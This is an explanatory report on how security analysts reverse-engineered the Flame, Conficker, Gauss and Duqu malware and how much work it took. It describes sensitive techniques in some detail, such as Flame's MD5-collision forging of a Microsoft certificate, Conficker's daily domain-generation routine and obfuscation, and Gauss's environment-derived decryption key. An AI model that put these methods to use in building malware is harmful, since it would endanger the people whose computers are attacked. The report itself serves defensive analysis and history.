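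Gadget was part of the most important discovery about Flame, which was that it could infect fully updated Windows 7 computers over a local network by impersonating Windows Update. An infected computer redirected other computers' update requests through itself, then sent them Flame as an update with a valid Microsoft signature. Kaspersky had noticed the infections before the method was known, and had suspected a zero-day. Microsoft warned the public on 3 June and blocked the certificates involved.

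Microsoft's *Flame malware collision attack explained* (6 June 2012) describes how the attackers obtained the signature. A signature on a certificate covers a hash of its contents, here a 128-bit value calculated with an old method called MD5. If two certificates have the same hash, a signature on one is also valid for the other. Researchers had known since 2004 how to produce such pairs, called collisions, and by 2009 they could do so for certificates with meaningfully different contents.

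Microsoft ran a licensing service that still signed certificates with MD5. Versions of Windows before Vista would have accepted software signed with one of these certificates, but Vista and later versions rejected it because the certificate contained a field they couldn't interpret and weren't allowed to ignore. The attackers therefore needed a certificate without that field. They predicted the serial number and dates the service would put on its next certificate, then prepared two certificates with the same hash, a harmless one and one without the field. They had the service sign the harmless one and copied the signature to the other.

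Microsoft's engineers noticed that the forged certificate lacked several fields their service always added. Those fields were inside another field that Microsoft never used, where Windows would not look for them. The account names five people, including its writer, and appeared nine days after Kaspersky's announcement.

### Three years on 256 bytes

Understanding how the attackers had calculated the collision took much longer. Marc Stevens, a cryptographer at the Dutch research institute CWI, had helped develop the earlier attacks on MD5 and at first assumed that Flame used his own method. Within days, according to CWI, he found that it used an unknown variant. The harmless certificate was lost, but he had software that could reconstruct its colliding part from the forged one.

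The relevant part of the forged certificate is only 256 bytes long, in four blocks of 64 bytes. Fillinger and Stevens worked out most of the attack from these blocks and their reconstructed counterparts in *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware* (2015). They found that the last two blocks cancelled random differences that the first two had let through. By their best estimate, each attempt took about 40,000 hours on one processor core, or three days on roughly 560 cores. The attackers probably needed many attempts because they had to guess the serial number correctly.

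A method published in 2009 would have needed about one twenty-seventh of the attackers' computation. The attackers had expertise, but Fillinger and Stevens saw no sign of techniques superior to the public ones. They could not determine which algorithms the attackers had used for some of the steps. In his earlier master's thesis, *Reconstructing the Cryptanalytic Attack behind the Flame Malware* (2013), Fillinger had proposed an explanation for one feature of the collision but noted that nobody could test it conclusively with a single example.

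### What the servers revealed

In September 2012 Kaspersky's *Full Analysis of Flame's Command & Control servers* reported on a study with Symantec, the German government's computer emergency team and ITU-IMPACT, a cybersecurity body linked to the United Nations. The investigators had obtained a copy of one server's files. Most of the server's programs were scripts, which are stored as source code, so their comments were intact. The comments included the nicknames of four programmers and dates going back to 3 December 2006.

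Kaspersky had estimated in May that most of Flame was no older than 2010, though it thought earlier versions very likely existed. CrySyS Lab had suggested that Flame had been active for five to eight years, partly because in December 2007 a security firm had seen a file with the same name as Flame's main module. The server dates fitted CrySyS Lab's estimate better.

A forgotten log on another server also raised the estimate of Flame's reach. In just over a week that spring, 5,377 internet addresses had contacted the server, 3,702 of them in Iran and 1,280 in Sudan. The first reports had counted a few hundred infections, but Kaspersky now thought there had probably been more than 10,000 victims. The investigators could not read the stolen files, because the server encrypted them so that only the attackers could decrypt them.

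The scripts could also communicate with four kinds of malware, which the programmers had labelled SP, SPE, FL and IP. FL was Flame. Kaspersky later identified SPE as miniFlame, a small spying program that could work with Flame or alone. The numbering in the code suggests that IP was the newest of the four. Kaspersky had redirected some of the attackers' internet addresses to its own computer to see which infected machines would connect. No machine ever connected using SP or IP, and analysts know of those two only from the server scripts.

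Kaspersky also corrected its view of who built Flame. In May it saw no major similarities to Stuxnet and thought that separate groups had probably developed the two. Weeks later it found that the 2009 version of Stuxnet contained a Flame module, and in 2015 it wrote that it had been wrong.

### What nobody found or published

Nobody has publicly explained how Flame got onto the first computer in a network. The false update and the other known methods let Flame spread from an already infected machine or a USB stick. Kaspersky wrote in May 2012 that it had not seen the original route, and it did not name one in its 2015 retrospective.

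Some of the units have no full public description either. Matrosov and Rodionov's slides show Driller and a unit called DB_Query in a diagram of the main module, but don't explain what they do. CrySyS Lab guessed that Headache held settings for several attacks. Such guesses were sometimes wrong. The lab thought a component called Jimmy most likely took screenshots, but Bitdefender, which studied it separately, described it as one of the parts that stole documents.

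Kaspersky had promised a complete analysis of the main module in later posts. On 20 July, ESET's *Flame in-depth code analysis of mssecmgr.ocx* (2012) said that many facts about the module's internal structure were still undisclosed, and aimed to supply some of them. ESET's *Flamer analysis framework reconstruction* (2012) compared several versions on 2 August. These posts explain how the module was built, but no complete account of what it did seems to have appeared. When a reader asked years later for technical records of how the company had first detected Flame, Kaspersky replied that it had published all its reports on its website and that anything missing there was "most likely" not available anywhere.

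### How much work it took

The published reports say little about hours or team sizes.

| Team | Dates of the work or reports | People named | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrySyS Lab | May 2012 | None in the report | Overview of files, encryption and behaviour |
| Kaspersky | May to September 2012 | Team size not stated | Units, servers, links to other malware |
| Microsoft | Report on 6 June 2012 | Five | The forged certificate |
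| Matrosov and Rodionov | Posts in July and August 2012 | Two | Structure of the main module |
| Fillinger and Stevens | June 2012 to 2015, not continuous | Two | The collision attack |

A rough total is possible with some assumptions. CrySyS Lab credited its report only to an "Analysis Team", but *The Cousins of Stuxnet* (Bencsáth, Pék and colleagues, 2012), a paper from that November, lists four of the lab's researchers as authors. If all four worked full time on Flame throughout May, they contributed four analyst-months. ESET's two analysts contributed a little over four if they worked full time from the announcement to 2 August. Three people at Kaspersky, an invented number, would have contributed about 11 by mid-September. The total is roughly 20 analyst-months, close to the working figure for Stuxnet and about a twentieth of the 360 that the ten-year forecast implies. It leaves out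 Microsoft, the cryptographic research and the firms that studied single components, but even doubling it would give only about a ninth of 360.

### Which forecast was right?

If "fully understand" means that someone has read all of Flame's own code and explained it in public, the forecasts of several months, one year and ten years were all too short, since the gaps were still there in 2022. But this doesn't show that Gostev's arithmetic was right, because he was estimating how long the work would take if people did it, and they mostly stopped. Malpedia, a catalogue of malware research, lists nothing on Flame between 31 May 2012 and August 2016, though it omits several studies from those years, so the real decline was less abrupt.

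Analysts had good reasons to stop. By the autumn of 2012 they knew what Flame stole and how it spread within a network, antivirus programs detected it, and Microsoft had closed the update route. The operators had also abandoned it. In late May they sent out a module that deleted Flame from infected machines, and researchers could read the list of Flame's files it contained. Working out what Bunny did after that would have protected hardly anybody. If the estimates are judged by how long Flame was worth a firm's time, "several months" was about right and a year was longer than needed.

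Analysts may still have missed a later version of Flame by stopping. In *Flame 2.0*, Guerrero-Saade and Cutler (2019) report a version built in February and March 2014, when everyone thought Flame was dead, and probably used until 2016. They found it through a leftover piece of text that revealed when the attackers had compiled a file. CrySyS Lab had printed an example of that text in its May 2012 report, but attributed it to the wrong library, so other analysts could have searched for new samples the same way years earlier. The attackers had also corrected their biggest mistake by encrypting the new version's modules with a key that was not in the file, and Guerrero-Saade and Cutler could not read them.

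## What did analysts learn about Conficker, and what did they never learn?

Analysts worked out almost everything Conficker did, but couldn't say what its makers wanted it for. Nobody doubted that Flame was a spying program, even though its analysts left parts of its code unexplained.

Conficker started to spread on 20 or 21 November 2008, four weeks after Microsoft patched the Windows flaw it exploited. Many computers still lacked the patch, and the worm joined those it infected into a botnet, a group of machines that an operator can control remotely. According to Bowden's *The last word*, Phillip Porras first noticed it on 20 November on a honeypot, an unprotected computer that researchers leave online to catch malware. Porras worked at SRI International, a non-profit research institute in California. He and two colleagues there, Hassen Saidi and Vinod Yegneswaran, wrote some of the most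 detailed public reports on the worm.

| Variant | First seen | Names computed per day | Main change | SRI's first description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20–21 November 2008 | 250 | Original version | 4 February 2009 |
| B | 29 December 2008 | 250 | Spreads by USB stick and guessed passwords | 4 February 2009 |
| B++ | 16 February 2009 | 250 | Accepts new programs from any internet address | 18 February 2009 |
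| C | 4–5 March 2009 | 50,000 | Infected computers pass files to one another | 8 March 2009; file-passing code in full on 21 September |

The letters follow SRI's usage. Microsoft called B++ "C" and called C "D", so dates in other accounts can seem to conflict.

### Variants A and B

Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran had to unpack Conficker before they could analyze it for *An Analysis of Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points* (2009). The outer layer was UPX, a common packing program, but the code underneath was still packed. They ran the worm, let it unpack itself, copied the code out of memory and built a complete program file around the copy. They could then read the code in the disassembler IDA Pro.

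Variant A spread only through the Windows flaw. Variant B also spread by copying itself to USB sticks and trying more than 240 common passwords on shared folders, and it shut down antivirus programs. It has 297 functions, nearly three times as many as the ransomware Babuk.

When a new sample arrived on 16 February, the SRI team at first dismissed it as a repackaged variant B because it computed the same domain names. A closer comparison showed that the makers had changed three of the 297 functions and added about 39. SRI International's *Conficker Diary* (2009) dates the published description to 18 February. The team could publish within two days because it had already read most of the code.

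### A new list of names every day

A botnet's operator needs a way to send it orders. Operators of earlier botnets typically used a few dozen fixed domain names (internet addresses such as example.com), which defenders could find and block. Conficker instead computed a new list every day. In variant A the routine works like this:

1. The worm contacts one of six well-known websites, such as Google or Baidu, and reads the date from the reply.
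2. It turns the date into a large number, then divides, multiplies and adds using constants stored in its code. The result is a seed, the starting value for a formula that produces a series of random-looking numbers. The same seed always produces the same series.
3. The worm uses one number from the series to set the length of a domain name, between 5 and 11 letters. It then takes another number for each letter, divides it by 26 and uses the remainder to choose from a to z. If the number is 30, for example, the remainder is 4 and the letter is e.
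4. It uses one more number to choose an ending from .com, .net, .org, .info and .biz.
5. After making 250 names this way, the worm tries to contact them. If a server at one of them offers a program, the worm downloads it, checks its digital signature and runs it.

Variant A went through its list of domain names every three hours, and variant B every two. Variant B generated its list with different constants and three additional domain endings, so the two variants never produced the same list.

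The makers only had to register one of the day's names and put a signed program there. But the list depended only on the date and the constants, so anyone who had recovered the routine could compute it for any future day. In *A Foray into Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points*, Porras, Saïdi and Yegneswaran printed the routine as short, readable code. They also computed the names for several months ahead, registered some of them and counted the infected machines that connected to them.

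By registering the names, defenders could keep the makers' programs from reaching infected machines, but they couldn't run programs of their own there, such as a clean-up tool. Conficker ran a downloaded program only if its signature matched a key stored in the worm, and only the makers had the secret key needed to produce such signatures.

Reading the code also helped correct estimates of the botnet's size. Each infected computer reported how many others it had infected, and F-Secure had used these reports to estimate the total. When the SRI team added up the counts for just seven countries, it got more than 27 million infections. SRI's own estimate for early February was under one million active computers with variant A and under three million with B. Eric Chien of Symantec, later one of the three Stuxnet analysts, had found a likely reason the counts were too high. Conficker closed the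 Windows flaw it exploited but left an opening for other copies of the worm, which could infect the same machine again and raise the count each time.

### Registering the names first

The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, draws on interviews with 15 people who fought the worm. According to the study, many researchers recovered the domain routine "with relative ease". Some began paying to register names one at a time. In late January and early February 2009 they began working with Microsoft, antivirus companies, the registries that run endings such as .com, and ICANN, the organisation that coordinates domain names. ICANN waived its fees. By 12 February, when the group announced itself, it had registered every name that Conficker would compute over the next ten days.

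To do all this, the defenders needed only one routine, its constants and confidence that they had copied it correctly, not a complete account of the worm. They also needed these quickly. Several interviewees told the Rendon Group that six months would have been far too late.

*Conficker C Analysis* (Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran, 2009) appeared on 8 March, three days after the team's sample of variant C was captured, and the team revised it until 4 April. Variant C was set to compute 50,000 domain names a day from 1 April, under more than 100 endings, most of them country codes such as .cn. A member of the group wrote in SecurityWeek that blocking 250 names a day had been almost manageable by hand. The group had about three weeks to persuade registries around the world to help, and most of them cooperated.

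Each computer infected with variant C would try only 500 of the 50,000 names a day, so if the defenders missed one name, about one in a hundred of these computers would contact it. On 1 April the group blocked all the names, and nothing happened.

The group's worst failure came earlier, in March, when it left two or three of the domain names on variant B's shorter list unregistered (the Rendon Group gives both figures). The worm's makers used the gap to upgrade more computers to variant C, which nearly a million machines moved to in all. The study mainly attributes the failure to human error, including mistakes in preparing the lists. The analysts had recovered the routine correctly, but the defence also depended on volunteers doing a dull task perfectly every day.

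### Six months on one module

Variant C also had a peer-to-peer module that let infected computers find one another and pass on new programs without using domain names. This was the only part of Conficker whose structure its makers had heavily obfuscated. *Conficker C P2P Protocol and Implementation* (Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran, 2009) describes three obstacles and how the team got past them.

The makers had hidden which Windows functions the module called. Programs call these functions to open files or connect to other computers, and analysts can infer a good deal about the surrounding code from the functions' names. The module called 88 of them through a table of addresses, so their names didn't appear at the calls. The SRI team built a database of more than 50,000 Windows functions, then narrowed down which one each call used from the number and types of values the module passed and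 where the result went next.

The makers had also cut functions into pieces, scattered the pieces around the file and connected them with jumps. One short function, which checks whether an internet address belongs to a private network, was spread across five places. SRI's software put the pieces back together, and a decompiler turned the function into one line that compares the start of the address with 43200, 10 and 4268. These match the usual private ranges, which begin with 192.168, 10 and 172.16. The first and last numbers look different because the processor stores their two bytes in reverse order.

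Finally, the makers had changed how functions pass values to one another. Compilers use a few standard patterns for this, and decompilers rely on those patterns to work out how many values a function receives. The module mixed the patterns unpredictably, so the decompiler got the number wrong and produced misleading code. The team wrote another tool to restore a standard pattern.

The module had to run on every infected computer, so it contained everything the analysts needed, unlike code encrypted with a missing key. SRI published a full decompiled version on 21 September, 200 days after the sample was captured. If all three authors had worked on nothing else, they would have spent about 20 analyst-months on it, compared with seven or eight for variants A and B. Both figures are upper limits, since the team also spent time on earlier reports and reusable tools.

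The obfuscation delayed the useful findings much less than it delayed the complete account. SRI released a scanner for variant C's peer-to-peer activity on 3 April, less than a month after the capture. Vitaly Kamlyuk of Kaspersky and three analysts at Symantec had described the protocol before SRI's September report, which confirmed and extended their work.

The protocol turned out to be simple. Two infected computers compare the version numbers of the programs they hold, and the one with the newer program sends it to the other. The program runs inside Conficker and can change the worm while it is running. In one mode, the program never reaches the hard disk. SRI's table still labels one 26-byte field in the messages "System summary information?", and the question mark is SRI's.

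Even with the complete code, defenders could not stop the makers from distributing programs through the peer-to-peer network, because the programs were signed and there was no registry to ask for help. The code did help settle an argument about the 50,000 names, which some members of the Working Group suspected were a decoy to keep them busy. Variant C used the names only if the peer-to-peer module failed to start or had no program to share. This shows that the makers had come to rely less on the names, though it doesn't prove that they intended a decoy.

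### How many people, and how much work

By late March at least 300 people were on the Working Group's mailing list, but most of them registered domain names, ran servers that collected calls from infected machines, or dealt with registries and the press rather than reading code. About a dozen people made the main decisions. The group set up a subgroup for malware analysis in mid-March, though much of the analysis took place outside the group. Nobody from SRI had joined when the institute published its first report.

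Some of the analysts' work overlapped. Symantec published 14 blog entries on the worm between November 2008 and February 2009, according to its report *The Downadup Codex* (2009). Downadup is another name for Conficker. SRI and Symantec publicly disagreed over which of them had first described the B++ variant.

*Know Your Enemy* (Leder and Werner, 2009), written for the Honeynet Project, a volunteer research organisation, concentrated on detecting and removing the worm. Conficker sets named markers in a computer's memory so that older versions don't run alongside newer ones. Leder and Werner wrote a "vaccine" that sets these markers first, which keeps the worm from starting. They hadn't yet studied in detail how the newer variants hash files, and they saw little point in attacking the signatures because forging one was practically impossible. At the Working Group's request, they left a section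 on exploitable weaknesses in the worm out of the public version.

The Rendon Group writes that fighting Conficker took "hundreds of man-hours", which is probably too low. Even 900 hours would be less than six months of full-time work for one person, or three hours for each person on the mailing list. If the dozen people in the core group each worked ten hours a week on Conficker in February and March, they alone would have spent about 1,000 hours. Many members had other full-time jobs and worked on Conficker at night and at weekends.

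The cost in money is also unknown, because the group had no central finances and its members supplied their own resources. No interviewee suggested more than four or five full-time staff when asked what paid help they would have wanted. One interviewee mentioned a task involving reverse engineering and encryption that would have taken at least six months. The group never started it because its members didn't expect to work together for that long.

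### What was it for?

In their conference paper, Porras and colleagues wrote that the botnet's "true main purpose has yet to be fully understood". More time with the code would probably not have helped much. Stuxnet contained a description of the equipment it was supposed to damage, but Conficker was mainly a means of delivering whatever signed program its makers chose to send. Analysts could tell that the makers were able to send spam, steal data or attack other networks, but not which of these they had planned.

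Variant A contained one hint about who made Conficker. From 1 December 2008 it tried to download Antivirus XP, a fake antivirus product, from a website that soon went offline. The product came from Baka Software, a company registered in Kiev. Variant A also avoided computers with a Ukrainian keyboard setting, as the installer for Antivirus XP did. Criminals sometimes spare their own country so that the local police have less reason to pursue them.

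SRI found another clue while monitoring one of variant A's domain names. On 27 December, it received two requests in the format that variant B would use. Variant B didn't appear until two days later, and its code stopped it from contacting any of its domain names before 1 January. Whoever sent the requests seems to have known the format in advance, perhaps because they were testing it. One request came from Kiev. Porras and colleagues thought the evidence was worth following up but warned that the link to Antivirus XP could be a deliberate diversion.

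The makers finally used the botnet in April 2009. They sent out another variant, E, through the peer-to-peer network, and it installed the spam program Waledac and a fake antivirus product called SpyProtect 2009. Variant E was set to delete itself on 3 May, and the Rendon Group knew of no later update when it finished its study the following year. Waledac came from other criminals, so many researchers concluded that Conficker's makers had rented out the botnet. Others thought this purpose was too mundane for such a capable worm and suggested that it was a state weapon, a test of the world's defences or a distraction from other malware. The Rendon Group found no confirmation for any of these theories.

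Journalist Mark Bowden wrote about Conficker for The Atlantic in 2010. A summary of Bowden (2010), in *The Enemy Within*, says that a few hundred people could recreate how the worm worked, but nobody except its maker fully understood why it existed. That August, Rodney Joffe, who had led the Working Group, told The Register (2010) that Conficker was not a failed experiment. He also rejected the idea that its makers had left it idle because they feared the police.

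The arrests that followed fit the early clues. According to *Conficker worm*, an online encyclopaedia article, police arrested three Ukrainians in 2011, but there is no record of their prosecution. A fourth man, Mikael Sallnert, pleaded guilty in the United States and received a 48-month sentence. The article repeats the common explanation that the worm's makers didn't dare use it because it had drawn too much attention. Bowden gave his own account of why they abandoned the botnet in a 2019 New York Times article. *Report Details Why the Conficker Botnet Was Abandoned* (Bekker, 2019) covered that account and noted that the makers had used the botnet only for a fake antivirus campaign that earned little.

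Selling fake antivirus software is the best-supported motive, since Conficker tried to install such software in its first weeks and did install it in its last known update. Kiev is a plausible origin, but the public evidence for it consists of a keyboard check, one suspicious connection and arrests that led to no known trial. Analysts still have only opinions about why the makers put so much work into the worm and then used it so little.

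## Why have some parts never been read?

Analysts had Conficker's code but did not know the motive behind it. With Gauss, they also could not read some of the code, even though they had the file that contained it. Kaspersky found Gauss in June 2012 while searching for programs built like Flame. *Gauss*, published that summer on Kaspersky's research site Securelist, describes eight modules, several named after mathematicians, and reports about 2,500 infected computers, two-thirds of them in Lebanon.

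One module, Godel, copied a second spying program onto USB sticks. When someone plugged the stick into another computer, that program collected details of the system and its network and saved them in a hidden file on the stick. Analysts could read the code that did this. But some versions also carried three encrypted sections and a larger encrypted block of data, which was probably the actual payload. Alexander Gostev said in a Kaspersky press release (2012) that the block was big enough to hold sabotage code like Stuxnet's.

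### A key made from the victim's computer

Stuxnet's conditions for an attack were in readable code, even if nobody at first knew what the value 9500h meant. Godel's makers stored only a hash of what they were looking for, and they made the decryption key from the thing itself. Securelist's *The Mystery of the Encrypted Gauss Payload* sets out the procedure:

1. The program reads Path, a Windows setting that lists the folders where the system looks for programs, and splits it into separate entries.
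2. It adds the name of every item in the Program Files folder whose first character comes after "z" in the standard character table. This leaves out names that begin with an English letter or a digit. Arabic and Hebrew names qualify, as do names that begin with certain symbols, such as "~".
3. It forms every possible pair from the combined list and joins the two names in each pair. In Kaspersky's test example, the location of a user's Chrome browser is followed by "~dir1".
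4. It adds a salt, which is a fixed value of 16 bytes stored in the file, and calculates the MD5 hash of the result. It then hashes the hash, 10,000 times over.
5. It compares the outcome with a hash stored in the file. If no pair matches, it stops.
6. If a pair matches, it takes that pair again, adds a different salt and a counter, and repeats the 10,000 rounds. Windows turns the result into a key for RC4, an old and simple cipher, which decrypts the first section. The program looks for a known four-byte value to confirm that this worked, raises the counter by one and decrypts the next section in the same way.
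7. After decrypting all three sections, it runs the code at the start of the first.

Kaspersky's analysts understood every step but didn't have the pair of names. Anyone can check a guess against the stored hash, but nobody can reverse MD5 in practice. The best known method would take about 2^123 steps, compared with 2^128 for trying everything. The MD5 weakness that Flame's makers exploited doesn't help anyone find an input that matches a given hash. Even if a wrong pair happened to match the stored hash, it would produce the wrong key, because the program calculates the key with a different salt.

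On the intended computer, a combined list of 30 entries would give the program only 900 pairs to test, which would take a few seconds at most. An analyst with a copy of that computer's disk could run the same routine and read the payload the same day.

### What guessing would cost

Kaspersky tried millions of combinations of known names without success. On 14 August 2012 it asked cryptographers and mathematicians for help, and published the salts, the stored hashes and the first few bytes of encrypted data from four samples. Each sample has its own salt, so anyone testing a guess has to hash it separately for each one. The different salts also make it impossible to tell from the hashes whether the four samples targeted the same computer.

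The cryptographer Matthew Green expected guessing to work eventually. He saw no useful weakness in RC4 or MD5, but he thought 10,000 rounds were too few to stop someone with rented graphics cards. At the end of that year Jens Steube, who wrote the password-cracking program hashcat, released a free tool to do the guessing. According to Securelist's *Hashcat’s GPU-accelerated Gauss encryption cracker* (2012), the tool tested 489,000 pairs a second on a single graphics card, over 30 times as many as on an ordinary processor.

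Suppose someone has enough hardware for 10^11 MD5 operations a second. Testing one pair takes about 10^4 operations, so the hardware tests about 10^7 pairs a second, roughly as many as 20 of the cards Steube used. With ten million possible program names and a thousand likely Path entries, there are 10^10 pairs, and the search takes about 17 minutes. If there are instead a hundred million possible Path entries, there are 10^15 pairs, and the search takes 10^8 seconds, or about three years. A thousand times as much hardware would reduce that to a little over a day.

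Searching for the 128-bit RC4 key directly, without guessing any names, is hopeless. There are about 3.4 × 10^38 possible keys, and trying them all would take around 10^20 years even at 10^11 keys a second.

A large enough budget can pay for a search of 10^15 pairs, but the search succeeds only if the right pair is among them. The right name may belong to in-house software that appears on no public list. It may not belong to a program at all, because the routine accepts any item in the Program Files folder, including one that other malware had put there. Some Windows folders have long random identifiers in curly brackets as names, and the opening bracket comes just after "z" in the character table. If the attackers chose such a name, guessing it is about as hard as guessing the key. A failed search rules out the names tried but reveals almost nothing about the rest.

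Boldizsár Bencsáth of CrySyS Lab was more pessimistic than Green. He told Dark Reading's *Crypto Experts Called On To Crack Cyberspy Tool's Encryption* (2012) that he didn't expect anyone to break the encryption without more information from victims. His lab set up an online service for detecting Gauss and, according to *The Cousins of Stuxnet*, was collecting information that might help with decryption. Roel Schouwenberg of Kaspersky warned in the same 2012 article that even a decrypted payload would not directly reveal which system the attackers were after. That would be true if someone found only the RC4 key, but anyone who guessed the pair would also learn two names from the target computer, which might be enough to identify the software.

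As of late 2026, nobody appears to have publicly reported decrypting the payload. This fits Bencsáth's prediction better than Green's, but it is weak evidence about how hard the search is, because nobody has published how many pairs people tried or when they gave up. Somebody may also have succeeded privately. An intelligence agency or a victim with the right computer would have little reason to announce it.

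Other attackers use the same technique, which security specialists call environmental keying. MITRE ATT&CK's *Execution Guardrails* (2020) lists several examples, including a group called APT41 that derived a key partly from the serial number of the victim's disk volume. *Ключ к вредоносу — серийный номер диска* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Kaspersky has found spying programs in Central Asia whose key is a disk's serial number. These schemes vary widely in strength. A Windows volume serial number has 32 bits, so it has about 4.3 billion possible values. If nothing else secret went into the key, the hardware in the example above would try them all in about seven minutes, even with Godel's 10,000 rounds.

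### A language nobody recognised

Kaspersky had already asked the public for help once that year, with a large piece of Duqu's main component, and had an answer within two weeks. The piece communicated with the command-and-control servers. According to Securelist's *The Mystery of the Duqu Framework*, most of the component looked like ordinary C++, but this piece used no C++ functions. Like Flame's C++ code, it was built from objects, and the analysts identified 60 kinds, but these didn't follow the usual C++ layout. Each object contained its own table of functions, and the table's position could vary between kinds of object. There was also no consistent way of passing a function the address of the object it worked on.

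The analysts could already summarise in a few lines how the code opened a network connection and reacted when data arrived, but they couldn't say what language or tool had produced it. They had ruled out C++, Objective C, Java, Python, Ada and Lua, among others, after what they called "countless hours of analysis". They hoped that identifying the language or tool would tell them something about the programmers.

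In March 2012 they published their description and asked whether anyone recognised the code. Securelist's *The mystery of Duqu Framework solved* reports more than 200 comments and over 60 e-mails in reply. People suggested Lisp, Forth, Erlang, Google's Go and various old compilers. Several proposed object-oriented C, in which programmers build objects by convention because C has no built-in support for them. One commenter was 99 per cent sure that the code came from Microsoft's compiler, because of details such as which part of the processor it used first for temporary storage.

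Igor Soumenkov, a malware specialist at Kaspersky, tested this by writing a C version of one of Duqu's functions and compiling it with different versions and settings of Microsoft's compiler. The 2008 version with two specific settings reproduced the original instruction for instruction. The 2005 version gave slightly different code, as did changing the order of operations in the source. This is very strong evidence of how that function was written and compiled, and the rest of the 95 kilobytes was built in a similar style. SecurityWeek's *Mystery of Programming Language Used in Duqu Framework Solved* reports that the answer came less than two weeks after the appeal.

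Soumenkov was less certain about the rest. He thought the programmers had probably used a set of shortcuts to generate the repetitive parts of the code, but he couldn't rule out that they had typed or copied everything by hand. The closest public toolkit he could find came out only after Duqu was in circulation. He also concluded that the programmers were experienced, "old-school" developers, who might distrust C++ or want code that runs on many systems. He based this largely on what other programmers had told him about why they prefer C. He also thought the code might have come from an existing software project. If so, its style is evidence about the people who wrote that project, who may have had nothing to do with Duqu.

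Kaspersky could easily check a proposed answer in both cases, by compiling some code for Duqu or hashing a pair of names for Gauss. (Hidden triggers in neural networks raise a similar problem, since a trigger is much easier to test than to find.) The appeals differed in how many people might know the answer. Thousands of programmers had seen object-oriented C, and only one of them needed to see the post. Very few people outside the attackers' circle may know the name that Godel looks for, and those who do may not know that it matters.

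### What would fill the gaps

The parts of these programs that more reading would not explain fall into four groups.

| Why the part is unexplained | Examples | Would more analyst time help? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| The key is not in the sample | Godel's payload, the modules of the later Flame | Only if the key comes from something guessable | A copy of the target computer, or the key itself |
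| Analysts don't know the target | Stuxnet's device numbers and its table of 15 stages | Somewhat, if they know where to look | Engineers, manuals, photographs |
| Nobody has captured the part | Gauss's installer, the malware labelled SP and IP on Flame's servers | Only in searching for new samples | Another infected machine, an old upload |
| The fact is not in the code | Conficker's purpose, Stuxnet's authors | Rarely | Leaks, arrests, internal documents |

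The groups overlap. Godel's payload can't be read without a key, but anyone who knew enough about the target could produce that key. Duqu's analysts also lacked knowledge, but of programming tools rather than a target, which is probably why a public appeal worked so well.

The table leaves out parts that remain unread only because analysts stopped working on them. Several of Flame's units still have no full public description, but analysts have their code and could read it if someone paid for the time. Stuxnet's two small encrypted files may be another example, since the worm presumably had to decrypt them to read its own settings.

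When part of a program is missing, analysts learn more by looking for another copy than by rereading the one they have, as Symantec found with Stuxnet's disabled attack. Nobody has found a copy of Gauss that supplies its missing parts. Kaspersky saw only computers on which the modules were already installed, so it never found the installer or learned how the modules got there. None of the known modules could copy itself to a new computer, yet Kaspersky counted far more machines infected with Gauss than with Flame, and it wondered whether an unknown module contained a worm. Gauss could download new modules from its servers, but the servers went offline in mid-July 2012, while Kaspersky was still studying the malware.

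Gauss also has an unexplained font that may belong to either of the last two groups in the table. A module called Lagrange installs the font, named Palida Narrow, and Securelist found the module in only three of about 1,700 configurations. Analysts can read the code that installs the font but don't know what the font is for. One guess is that a website could check for it to recognise infected visitors. If so, the explanation is in the code of a website that nobody has identified. If the font had some other use, perhaps only its makers could explain it.

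More work on the code is least likely to answer questions about motive. The part of Gauss that collects credentials for Lebanese banks was never encrypted the way the Godel payload was, but the code doesn't show why the operators wanted those credentials. Decrypting the payload might settle that if it moves funds, but not if it only collects more data.

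## Does the work grow with the size of the program?

The ten-year forecast for Flame makes sense only if effort grows roughly in proportion to program size. The five best-known cases are a poor test of that because many of the figures are missing.

| Program | Size | Known analysts | Elapsed time | Understanding reached | What stayed open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | About 500 kilobytes | Three leading the work at Symantec, three in Langner's team; others unknown | Seven months to Symantec's last dossier, three years to Langner's full account | Mechanism and purpose, nearly complete | Damage done, a few small files, versions nobody recovered |
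| Flame | About 20 megabytes | At least nine named; Kaspersky's team size unknown | Four months for the main reports, three years for the forged certificate | Most of the mechanism; purpose in outline (spying) | First route into a network, several units |
| Conficker | Unknown in kilobytes; variant B has 297 functions | At least nine named; total unknown | Ten months | Mechanism, almost complete | Purpose, authors |
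| Gauss | Unknown | Unknown | Two months to Kaspersky's public appeal | Mechanism of the readable modules | Encrypted payload, installer, motive |
| Duqu | Total unknown; one piece is 95 kilobytes | One named; total unknown | Six months to the answer about its programming language | Purpose in outline (spying); how much of the mechanism is unknown | How its makers produced the repetitive code; other gaps unknown |

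Only Stuxnet and Flame have both a known size and enough staffing information to estimate the effort. Two programs are too few to establish a trend, especially when both effort estimates are rough.

### A rate from Stuxnet

Dividing Stuxnet's 500 kilobytes by 18 analyst-months gives about 28 kilobytes per analyst-month, or 1.3 kilobytes per working day. This rate is rough. It would be 42 kilobytes per analyst-month if the work took 12 analyst-months, and 24 if it took 21. At 18 analyst-months, it would be 38 if we used the combined size of Stuxnet's parts, 690 kilobytes, instead of the size of the file that carried them.

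At 28 kilobytes per analyst-month, Flame's 20 megabytes would take 720 analyst-months, or 60 analyst-years. The published work took roughly 20 analyst-months, less than 3 per cent of that. Flame's analysts left gaps, but the 720-month estimate could be right only if the few units they never described account for the other 97 per cent of the work.

Treating every kilobyte as equal is the more likely mistake, because much of Flame was library code, which an analyst doesn't have to explain. At Stuxnet's rate, the 900-kilobyte version of Flame's main module would take 32 analyst-months, which is fairly close to the 20 analyst-months for an incomplete account.

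| Work | Code | Estimated effort | Kilobytes per analyst-month |
|---|---|---|---|
| A routine malicious file | 10 to 15 kilobytes | Two days at most | At least 105 to 160 |
| Stuxnet | 500 kilobytes | 18 analyst-months | 28 |
| Flame, everything installed | 20,000 kilobytes | About 20 analyst-months | 1,000 |
| Flame, main module only | 900 kilobytes | About 20 analyst-months | 45 |

Excluding libraries brings Flame close to Stuxnet, but it doesn't explain the first row. Attackers also write routine malware themselves, yet analysts analyze it about four to six times as fast as they did Stuxnet.

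### How reverse engineers read

A possible explanation is that analysts don't read most of a program. They skim it, form a question and read only the code they need to answer it. If so, the work depends on how many questions they have and how much code they have to read for each, so a large program could take little more work than a small one.

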